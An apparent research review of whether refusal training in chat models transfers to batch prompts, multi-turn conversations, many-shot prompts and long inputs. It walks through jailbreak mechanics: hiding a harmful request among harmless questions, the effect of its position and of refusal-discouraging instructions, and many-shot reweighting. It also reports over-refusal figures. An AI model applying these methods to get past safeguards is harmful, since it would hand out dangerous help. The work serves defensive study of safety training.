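# Do Learned Refusals Carry Over to Input Structures Missing from Safety Training Data?

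## Refusal training and the structure of an input

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer as an assistant. Its developers want it to refuse to help forge a prescription but to answer an ordinary question about prescriptions.

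Developers use examples to teach models which requests to refuse. In most of the examples that researchers have described, a user asks a single question and the model refuses to answer. But people also paste many questions into one message, carry on long conversations, and ask about stacks of documents. Refusals learned from single questions may not carry over to these inputs, where a harmful answer would do just as much damage.

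### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. It learns to refuse mainly in post-training, which follows. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes a common order for post-training: supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them.

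Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. Developers take a prompt x and an example response y, and adjust the model to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that response:

NLL(y | x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the t-th token of the response, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. A lower NLL means a more probable response. When x is a harmful request and y is a refusal, each training step makes the refusal more likely after x. The formula depends on all of x, including its arrangement, and does not specify which features of x should trigger the refusal. If every harmful request in the data is also a short, standalone question, the training signal alone does not separate harmfulness from that format.

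Preference training uses two responses to each prompt, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers compare the model with a frozen copy from before this stage and minimise

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where p₀ is the frozen copy, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given shift away from the copy. The loss falls when the model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻ grows beyond that of the copy. For safety data, y⁺ is usually a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer.

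*TRACE* (2026), a study of safety in conversations, describes one small set of this kind unusually precisely. The set has 400 examples, with harmful requests from two public collections. The preferred responses include 222 distinct refusals, with a median length of 14 words, and 21 of the rejected responses are empty. Every example is a single question with a single answer, but the study tests its models on conversations of several turns. It states the link between the single-turn examples and these longer conversations as a formal assumption, "not a property of the data".

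Training only on refusals can teach a model to reject anything that sounds alarming, so developers often add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, systematically produce pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They replace the harmful terms in a request with empty slots, then fill the slots once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones.

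Safety examples make up a small share of post-training data. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, three safety collections supplied 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in SFT (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts in DPO (about 10%). The other prompts cover mathematics, programming, general chat and other subjects, and training on them can also affect refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured small models before and after DPO on general preference data and found that they had lost some of the refusals learned in SFT.

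### Turns, roles and the axes of structure

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which special markers separate the turns, or messages. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes its reply. Longer conversations repeat this pattern. Some models have further roles. Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, receives the output of search engines and other tools under a separate role from the user's. Ai2 introduced Olmo's chat markers only in fine-tuning, so the model learns about these particular markers only from post-training data.

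Input structure is the way content is arranged in this sequence, as distinct from what the content says. It can vary along several axes:

- the number of items, meaning separate questions or tasks (a prompt with several separate questions is a batch prompt);
- the order of the items, and the position of the harmful one;
- the number of turns;
- the number of shots, which are worked question-and-answer examples placed before the actual request (a many-shot prompt has dozens or hundreds);
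- the number of documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches texts and places them in the prompt for the model to draw on;
- the total length.

The request for help in forging a prescription could reach a model in any of the following forms, with its own words unchanged.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | Axes that differ from the lone request |
|---|---|---|
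| Alone | The request, in the user's only turn | None |
| Batch prompt | The request as the seventh of ten questions, the others harmless | Items, position, length |
| Conversation | The request in the user's fifth turn, after four harmless exchanges | Turns, position, length |
| Many-shot prompt | The request after a hundred worked examples | Shots, position, length |
| RAG | The request together with twenty retrieved reports | Documents, position, length |

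Length changes in every row but the first. An experimenter who adds a hundred shots therefore changes at least two things, the shots and the length. If refusals fall, the experimenter needs a comparison prompt of equal length without the shots to separate the two effects.

Input length is also where a model's abilities can most easily outgrow its safety data. Ai2 extended the input that Olmo 3 can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens in a separate stage before post-training, using a mix of about one-third long scientific documents and two-thirds shorter texts. Refusal examples can be much shorter than that. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which adapts Ai2's recipe for an earlier, smaller model, uses preference examples of at most 2,048 tokens. If a developer combined a long-context stage with safety data of that length, the model would be able to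 read a whole book but would have seen no example of a refusal at the end of one.

A dataset can vary widely in wording and topic but little in structure. In the templates of Neuwinger and colleagues, each original request yields three phrasings per language, and each phrasing receives up to five sets of harmful terms, which makes as many as 15 variants per language. Across 44 languages, the collection exceeds a million prompts. The wording varies, as do the substances, groups and events named, but each variant is still a single request. Coverage, the range of structures and topics that safety data represent, therefore has to be judged separately for structure and for topic.

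### Safety across equivalent inputs

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for safety to carry over between input structures. The definition starts with two sets of potentially harmful inputs and a linking, M, that pairs each input in one set with exactly one in the other. The linking is structural if the two inputs in every pair are semantically equivalent, meaning that they are equally harmful and convey the same core meaning. Two inputs convey the same core meaning if an embedding model (a program that turns texts into comparable lists of numbers) places them close together, or if a clearly specified transformation turns one into the other. A system is M-link safe if, whenever it responds safely to either input in a pair, it also responds safely to the other.

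Because the guarantee applies in both directions, outcomes must match within each pair, not just on average. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests when they stand alone and to 20 of the same 100 when they arrive over several turns. The two rates are equal, but if no request fails in both forms, 40 of the 100 pairs break the guarantee.

A model that answers every harmful request harmfully still counts as M-link safe, because the definition requires nothing of a model until it gives a safe response. The definition captures consistency, so it needs to be paired with a measure of harm. A strict guarantee is also hard to apply to models that sample their answers at random, since they may refuse an input once and comply the next time. Broomfield and colleagues repeat some tests and count an attack as successful if any run yields a harmful response.

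They also define structure broadly, including translation, ciphers, text shown as images, and requests split over several turns. Translation and ciphers add a complication because they change the words of a request, and a model may simply misread the result. Structure in the narrower sense of arrangement keeps the language and the words the same.

Strict equivalence in meaning fits some arrangements better than others. A request split across several turns means the same as the original, but placing it among nine harmless questions changes the meaning of the input, which now contains ten requests. The natural extension is to compare only the part of the answer that concerns the harmful request. Many-shot prompts fit even less well, because a hundred examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests change the prompt's content as well as its arrangement.

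### Measuring refusal and harm

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A quick way to compute it is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this method but noted that it does not check whether a response makes sense or contains harmful content, so they added a second score from a model trained to recognise harmful text.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer:

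ASR = harmful responses ÷ responses evaluated

ASR depends on what counts as a success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry and academic consortium, points out that the field has no standard definition. Some studies count any response without an explicit refusal, others any substantive attempt to help, and others only an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The same set of responses can produce very different rates under these three rules, so comparing ASR across studies gives weak evidence about the effect of input structure. A difference in ASR is stronger evidence when it comes from a single study that uses one judge and takes the request on its own as the baseline.

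A model can achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, so researchers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave no harmful answer to 200 English requests from the HarmBench collection, yet refused 31.8% of the harmless look-alikes in the multilingual version. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since their human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless in only 65% of cases. Tests of unfamiliar structures need harmless controls because a model that declines every long prompt would refuse a harmful request inside one without recognising it.

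NLL, the quantity that SFT lowers, can also serve as a measure. An experimenter fixes a response, puts the request into different input structures, and computes the probability of the response after each one. With natural logarithms, a response with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. NLL can reveal a gradual shift towards a harmful answer before the model gives one. It does not measure how often the model gives harmful answers, because a particular harmful response can become ten times more likely and still be very rare. Measuring NLL also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer in full.

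A model may neither refuse a harmful request nor comply with it, but instead misread it, overlook it, or produce something irrelevant. On the scale that Broomfield and colleagues use, a score of 0 covers both a refusal and a failure to decode the input, and their models properly understood only 2.83% of instructions presented as images in Welsh or Tamil. A low ASR on such inputs is therefore weak evidence of safety. The same problem could arise with plain English in an unfamiliar arrangement. For example, a model that loses track of the thirty-first question in a list of fifty will not give a harmful answer to it. One way to check for this is to put a harmless question in the same place and see whether the model answers it.

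Partial refusals need finer scoring. Maple and colleagues treat a refusal as an intermediate signal and rate the response on two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures the response's attitude to the harmful behaviour. A response scores 0 if it refuses or condemns the behaviour, 1 if it describes it neutrally, and 2 if it endorses it or complies as if the task were routine. Enablement measures how much the response helps. A response scores 0 if it offers nothing useful, 1 if it gives background or common knowledge, and 2 if it gives specific, actionable assistance. For nine of the benchmark's eleven kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only Enablement counts. A response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it scores 0 on Legitimization and 2 on Enablement, so it is a violation.

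Consider how this works for the batch prompt with nine harmless questions and one harmful one. A model might refuse the whole list, answer nine and decline the tenth, answer nine and skip the tenth without comment, or answer all ten with an apology attached to the harmful one. A search for "I'm sorry" could class the last reply as a refusal, although it is the only dangerous one. The MLCommons scales catch it. They do not distinguish between the other three replies, all of which are safe, even though refusing the whole list leaves the user without nine legitimate answers and skipping a question in silence may be an oversight. Only a score for each item separates these cases, and a study of batch prompts that reports one verdict per reply has thrown away much of what it set out to measure. (The benchmark itself contains only single-turn prompts, so it offers a method of scoring here rather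 than results on arrangement.)

Judging is also error-prone. On a set of human-labelled responses, the benchmark's automated judges passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Those responses must have been harder to judge than average, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers could not have produced the benchmark's overall unsafe rate of 18.65% under attack. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two arrangements may come from judging errors, particularly if one arrangement produces longer or odder replies.

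### Unpublished safety data

Testing whether refusal transfers to a structure missing from the safety data requires knowing what that data contained. For the leading commercial models, nobody outside the developer knows this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" about training data.

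Researchers who call a structure "unseen" are therefore usually inferring this, often from the model's behaviour. Broomfield and colleagues, for example, infer that plain English text is well represented in safety training because models handle it safely. That inference is sensible and good enough for building a defence, which is how they use it. As evidence about transfer it is circular, because it uses a model's failure on a structure to conclude that the structure was missing from training, then explains the failure by that absence. Success is just as hard to interpret, since a commercial model that refuses a harmful request in the fifth turn of a conversation may have generalised from single questions, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of five-turn conversations.

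Retraining experiments avoid this circularity because the experimenters choose the safety data themselves. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, reports that methods using single-turn safety data lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. However, if an experiment starts with a chat model that a company has already trained to refuse, the company's unknown safety data still influence the model.

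Fully open models avoid that problem, but their data take some work to use. The published tally for Olmo 3 Instruct sorts prompts by source and subject, with one category for 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, but doesn't count harmful requests by input structure. The preference data for Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 1B contain 378,301 pairs. None of their sources is labeled as safety data, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that some pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT stage. Anyone who wants to remove a structure from a model's refusal training therefore has to search the whole mixture, including data not labeled as safety.

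## What theory predicts about refusals in unfamiliar structures

### Abilities that outrun refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a prominent explanation for failed refusals. It studies jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a harmful answer from a model that has learned to refuse, and proposes two reasons they work. The first is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text, and far more kinds of text, than refusal training does, so a model acquires many abilities that its refusal examples never exercise. When a harmful request calls on one of those abilities, the model can carry it out but may not have learned to refuse it.

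The clearest case from Wei and colleagues is text in a standard encoding. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 encoded harmful requests, against 3% of the same requests in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, but about 91% of its replies were unclear, which they attribute to its inability to read the encoding. Its low rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't show that it was safer.

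Another of their examples, many random requests in a row, changes only how the input is arranged. It raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 44% for GPT-4 and from 0% to 47% for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Newer models replaced both long ago, but the explanation would still apply to any model whose developers extended its abilities without extending its refusal examples to match.

If a model refused because it had worked out what its answer would be used for, the arrangement of the input should matter less. However, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off neurons critical to a model's reasoning and concluded that current safety training is largely independent of deep reasoning. A refusal that depends on surface cues could disappear when a new arrangement removes them.

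It is less clear how quickly refusals should weaken with distance from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured this for emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated prompts too. The experimenters recorded the original model's internal activations on its future training prompts and on 822 prompts from a public chat collection. In all twelve settings, the further a prompt lay from the centre of the training data, the less the bad behaviour spread to it. If refusals spread the same way, which is still a conjecture, they would fade gradually as an arrangement departs from the single question, and developers could forecast the weak spots before training.

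### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues propose competing objectives as a second cause. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an input can bring these aims into conflict. The model may then comply with a harmful request, even one in a familiar form, because the other aims outweigh the refusal.

To tell the causes apart, an experimenter can keep the format fixed and change the surrounding instructions. In one such test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 22% of the time with an added instruction that worked against refusing, and 6% of the time with an innocuous instruction in the same format. In another, reversing the meaning of some added rules cut the rate from 25% to zero. Because the format stayed the same, its absence from safety training cannot explain these differences. To test for mismatched generalization, the experimenter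 can instead keep the instructions fixed and vary the format. If this is the cause, refusals should fail only in formats where the model answers harmless questions competently.

Retraining can also help separate the causes, though its success is only partial evidence of a coverage gap. Refusal examples in a new arrangement should close such a gap. Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models won't remove a conflict between objectives, because it is built into the training. But their own results suggest that examples can help against competing objectives too, at least in forms that the developers foresaw. They class role play mainly under competing objectives, and they report that every role-play jailbreak failed against Claude v1.3, which had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play. (It also refused a harmless request in the same form.)

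Some arrangements probably involve both causes. Ten questions in one message may be rare in safety data, but they also imply an instruction to answer all ten, which the model would violate by refusing one. In a many-shot prompt, a hundred answered questions are an unusual structure and also make another answer the most plausible continuation. Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly because the models were proprietary. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

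### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare without making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved what follows from this under certain assumptions. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

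P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. Before any prompt, P₋ has weight α, which may be tiny but must be above zero. The theorem also requires that the average score of P₋ stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt, and that the components remain distinguishable. They are distinguishable if, however long the text so far, the logarithm of the ratio of a new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ is more than β on average when the sentence is drawn from P₋.

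Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The proof works by reweighting. Text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ raises the weight of P₋, and after enough of it the whole mixture behaves almost like P₋ alone.

Because α enters only through its logarithm, making a behaviour rarer adds little protection. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between about one and seven sentences. At β = 5, training that made the bad component ten times rarer would add roughly half a sentence. They also tested Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the true P₋, they substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. When prompted with the copy's text,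 the chat model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences.

The theorem guarantees that such a prompt exists, but it does not estimate how often the prompts people actually write would have the same effect. Many long prompts should have none. Twenty retrieved reports on crop yields are presumably about as probable under P₋ as under P₊, so they would barely change the weights. Length matters only because a longer prompt has room for more evidence. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and it does not hold if training has removed the behaviour altogether or if real models do not divide into components that stay distinguishable.

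A further theorem covers conversations, where the model's replies become part of the prompt. Early replies are likely to be well behaved, which counts as evidence for P₊, so earlier refusals make later ones more likely. The user therefore needs more total text to elicit bad behavior than in a single prompt, and the extra amount grows with the length of the replies. Mismatched generalization suggests the opposite, because a fifth turn may itself be unfamiliar to a model trained on single questions. The large multi-turn losses reported in *SaFeR-Steer* fit this second view better, but the theorem does not rule them out because it only gives an amount of text that is sufficient.

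### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, apply similar reasoning to shots. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. They treat it as Bayesian updating. Each behaviour has a prior probability, and each example raises the odds of whichever behaviour predicts it better. For two behaviours, complying with harmful requests and refusing them, this comes to

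odds of compliance after n shots = prior odds × Rⁿ

where R is the probability of one shot under compliance divided by its probability under refusal. The table shows the resulting probability of compliance for invented values of the prior and of R.

| Shots | Prior 1 in 10,000, R = 4 | Prior 1 in 1,000,000, R = 4 | Prior 1 in 10,000, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
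| 7 | 62% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 4% |

Cutting the prior a hundredfold delays the switch to compliance by only three shots, from the seventh to the tenth. Lowering R to 1.5 instead, so that each shot is weaker evidence, delays it to the twenty-third. At R = 1, the switch would never happen, however many shots were given. A developer would therefore want to know whether refusal training changes the prior or R.

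According to Arora and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly changes a model's prior. They trained small models on sequences from five artificial text generators, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Modest amounts of SFT shifted the prior sharply but left the models' knowledge of the other generators largely intact, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. DPO disturbed that knowledge more. They also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the probability of that behaviour still rose to its ceiling.

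Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of shots, to match the power law that others had measured:

log odds after N shots = b + γN^(1−α)

In this formula, b is the prior log odds, and γ and α are fitted constants unrelated to the symbols in the theorem above. The probability should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Measured probabilities followed this curve in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism with up to 128 shots. Predictions for held-out conditions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. A developer who tested only the first flat stretch could wrongly conclude that the number of shots hardly matters. However, these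 questions tested whether the model would endorse statements, which is different from supplying harmful instructions.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) models prompts that mix harmful and benign examples. Each harmful example adds an amount a to the log odds of a harmful mode, and each benign example subtracts an amount b. Extra examples therefore favour the harmful mode only if the harmful share exceeds b/(a + b), which is one half when a and b are equal. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also expect harmful examples from different topics to count for more than near-duplicates. None of this gives a reason for refusals to fail in a batch prompt of nine harmless questions and one harmful one, because unanswered questions do not demonstrate compliance with harmful requests.

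The Bayesian account may be only a good approximation. Across seven instruction-tuned models, Arora and colleagues found that a logistic curve fitted about as well as their law (average errors of 0.160 and 0.163), and they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Their law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used artificial data.

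*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) provides more direct counter-evidence. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same, on average, as it conditions on more data sampled from those predictions. The tested models met this condition on short sequences but violated it on longer ones. If this finding is right, the simple update is least reliable for long prompts, which many-shot attacks rely on.

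### A learned limit in a toy model

Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, reproduced the pattern without language. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read points on a curve and predict the curve's height at a new position. Then they fine-tuned it to answer 0.5 wherever the curve rose higher, as a numerical counterpart of refusal. They next gave the fine-tuned model points from uncapped curves and asked for the height at a position where the curve was above 0.5. The more of these points they gave it, the more likely it was to predict a value above the cap.

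The result shows that contrary examples can undo a fine-tuned limit in a network that has no concept of harm, requests or assistants. Part of the effect may arise simply because more points also reveal the curve more exactly. A model given few points may stay under the cap because it has too little data to estimate the curve's height. Wilcoxson and colleagues claim no link to language models beyond similar behaviour.

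In a companion experiment, a model that had never been fine-tuned on the cap received capped points. It picked up the limit from them, but could revert to uncapped predictions in parts of the curve where it had seen no such points.

### Too many structures to cover

If refusals did not transfer at all, developers would have to include every structure in their safety data. If they distinguished five item counts, five positions for the harmful item, five turn counts and five lengths, they would have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Adding five shot counts and five document counts raises the total to 15,625, and crossing these with the eleven kinds of harm in the MLCommons benchmark gives 171,875. (Some combinations, such as a late position in a list of one, are impossible.) Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data has 110,295 safety prompts, which is fewer than one per combination. Wei and colleagues expect the problem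 to grow with scale, since each new ability multiplies the inputs that safety training has to handle.

Covering the axes one at a time would take little data, but refusals can fail on a combination even when they hold for each of its parts. Three techniques that Wei and colleagues tried separately on Claude v1.3 drew harmful answers to 0%, 16% and 38% of requests. Together they reached 66%, more than the sum. A compromise is to cover every pair of settings. For six axes of five settings each, a standard statistical design called an orthogonal array does this in 25 combinations. Covering all the pairs does not guarantee that a model would also refuse in the remaining 15,600 combinations, because that depends on how well its refusals transfer.

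Training may need less coverage of some axes, such as attack length, than of others. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that append machine-generated tokens to a request. For a simplified one-layer transformer on a regression task, it proves an upper bound on error that depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the attack lengths in testing and training. If test attacks become four times as long, training attacks need to be only twice as long to keep this term the same.

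In five open language models, training on attacks with 20 appended tokens cut the success rate of attacks with up to 120 appended tokens by at least 30%. Protection against other kinds of attack was less consistent. When a second model wrote the attack, the success rate against Vicuna-7B, an older open model, fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and training on longer strings brought no steady improvement. Refusals may therefore carry over fairly well to longer attacks, although results with 120 appended tokens are a poor guide to book-length prompts.

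### Predictions for experiments

The accounts disagree about enough cases for experiments to discriminate between them:

- Harmless questions or documents around a harmful request should weaken refusals if the safety data lacked that arrangement. On the Bayesian account they should do no damage, because they are not evidence for compliance.
- The same shots in a different order should have the same effect on a simple Bayesian learner. Mismatched generalization allows position to matter, particularly if the harmful request always stood in the same place in the safety data.
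- If refusal training changes mainly the prior, adding more single-question refusals should shift the many-shot curve towards higher shot counts and leave its shape alone. Refusals placed after many shots might also weaken each shot as evidence, which would flatten the curve.
- Putting refusals in a missing arrangement into the training data should restore refusal there. If it does so only for the topics in the added examples, developers have to cover combinations of structure and topic.
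- A model trained on long single requests and on short batch prompts should refuse a harmful item in a long batch prompt, provided that refusals combine across axes. If they do not, even generous coverage of each axis will leave most combinations exposed.

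## Several questions in one prompt: tests of number and order

Batch prompts are an ordinary way to use a language model. Many tasks come with a long block of shared instructions, and sending a dozen questions together means paying for the model to read that block once instead of twelve times. Batching need not reduce accuracy much. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave school maths problems to GPT-5.3-Chat, an OpenAI model, which solved 96.6% of them one at a time and 97.2% in groups of twelve. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 76.4%. Since models can handle batch prompts, mismatched generalization predicts that refusals will fail on them if the safety data lacked such prompts.

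### One harmful question among twelve

To test refusals, Kim and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. They put each one into a prompt with eleven harmless questions, usually maths problems. The harmful question came first for Microsoft's Phi-4 and second for the other five models. All the models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token.

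| Model | JailbreakBench, alone | JailbreakBench, in a batch | StrongREJECT, alone | StrongREJECT, in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 55% | 0.6% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 65% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 82% | 0.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 52% | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% | 0.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Average | under 1% | 62.2% | 0.4% | 66.6% |

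The commercial models resisted the attack only somewhat better than the small open ones (average success rates of 57% and 67% on JailbreakBench), although they resisted most other attacks. Kim and colleagues also ran seven published jailbreak methods on the JailbreakBench questions, and none succeeded more than 34% of the time on Claude or 22% on GPT-5.3.

The batch prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusals and warnings. To find out whether these instructions weakened the refusals, Kim and colleagues gave four of the models the harmful question alone with the same instructions. They did not test one of the four combinations of format (batch or single question) and instructions (present or absent).

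| JailbreakBench ASR, four models | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 0–2% | 1–3% |
| Harmful question among eleven harmless ones | Not tested | 52–66% |

In the table, adding eleven harmless questions to a prompt that already has these instructions raises ASR from 1–3% to 52–66%. This doesn't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the batch structure is the main driver, because they didn't test the batch without the instructions. On its own, the batch might raise ASR just as much, or very little. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the instructions introduce a competing objective and the batch arrangement may be a case of mismatched generalization, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The untested condition includes anyone who pastes twelve questions into a chat window without trying to prevent a refusal. The comparisons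 of number, order and topic use the same kind of prompt, so they have the same gap.

### How many questions, and in what order

ASR climbs steeply with the first few added questions and then levels off. When Kim and colleagues enlarged the batch from 12 questions to 90, ASR rose no further for Llama or Qwen3. The plateau starts at different batch sizes for different models. With the harmful question in the same place, going from seven questions to twelve changed ASR from 54% to 52% for GPT-5.3 and from 48% to 55% for Llama, but from 37% to 65% for Phi-4. This is fairly good news for anyone assembling safety data, since most of the change happens in short batches, which are easy to write.

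Order matters at least as much as number. Kim and colleagues moved the harmful question through a seven-question prompt and measured ASR on JailbreakBench at five positions:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 48% | 42% | 19% | 5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 37% | 17% | 14% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 51% | 54% | 44% | 39% | 33% |

With 100 questions per cell, a rate near 45% has a margin of error of about ten points, so Llama's first three figures are indistinguishable, but its fall to 5% is far too large to be chance. When the harmful question was asked alone with the same instructions, Llama gave harmful answers 3% of the time and Phi-4 1%. Adding six harmless questions therefore greatly raises these two models' rates of harmful answers if they follow the harmful question, but barely changes them if they precede it. GPT-5.3, by contrast, still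 gave harmful answers to a third of the harmful questions when they came last, compared with 1% when they were asked alone.

A coverage gap could produce this pattern. In single-question safety data, the harmful request always comes at the end of the user's turn, directly before the reply, as it does when it is the last of several questions. Another possible explanation is that a model answering in order has already written six harmless answers when it reaches the seventh question. According to Wolf and colleagues, a model's own well-behaved text makes further good behaviour more likely. The position table fits both explanations.

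Models do not seem to simply miss harmful items near the start of a list. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick out the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in a numbered list. In their main results, for Llama 3 8B, detection was best when those sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third, the reverse of the order for refusals. Position seems to have opposite effects on recognising that an item is harmful and declining to act on it, although finding harmful sentences copied from social media is a different test from responding to requests for help.

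The number of items had an effect in the same direction in both studies. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models missed more of the harmful ones. The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the true count, even though they picked the wrong sentences. A model could likewise detect that a batch contains something objectionable without linking it to a particular question.

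### What the other questions are about

Attacks succeeded less often when the companion questions were on the same topic as the harmful question. Replacing maths problems with related questions lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 55% to 31% for Llama, from 65% to 12% for Phi-4 and from 52% to 42% for GPT-5.3. The kind of unrelated question made less difference. Across maths, coin-flip puzzles, general instructions and a mixture, the rate stayed between 42% and 57% for Llama and between 72% and 82% for Qwen3.

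Adding more harmful questions made the models safer. In a batch of twelve, Llama's ASR fell from 55% with one harmful question to 45% with two and 32% with three. GPT-5.3's fell from 52% to 9% to zero. On the Bayesian account, harmful worked examples should have the opposite effect. The result suggests that refusal depends partly on how alarming the whole prompt is. This may also explain the result for related companions, because harmless questions close to a harmful topic tend to sound worrying themselves. The comparison may therefore have varied the prompt's overall tone as well as its topic.

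A developer who tested batches containing only harmful questions, which is a quick way to run a benchmark, would therefore overestimate the model's safety.

### Prompt length and worked examples

A prompt with twelve questions is longer than one with a single question, and it slightly resembles a many-shot prompt. Kim and colleagues ran several controls to rule out length and this resemblance as explanations for their results.

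To test the effect of prompt length, they padded a fixed twelve-question batch with irrelevant text that contained no questions. As the prompt grew from 936 to 4,000 tokens, Qwen3's ASR fell from 82% to 79%. They also ran an attack that hides the request in a long related text. On Llama, this attack had an ASR of 40% with an average of 6,654 tokens, compared with 55% for a batch of 906 tokens.

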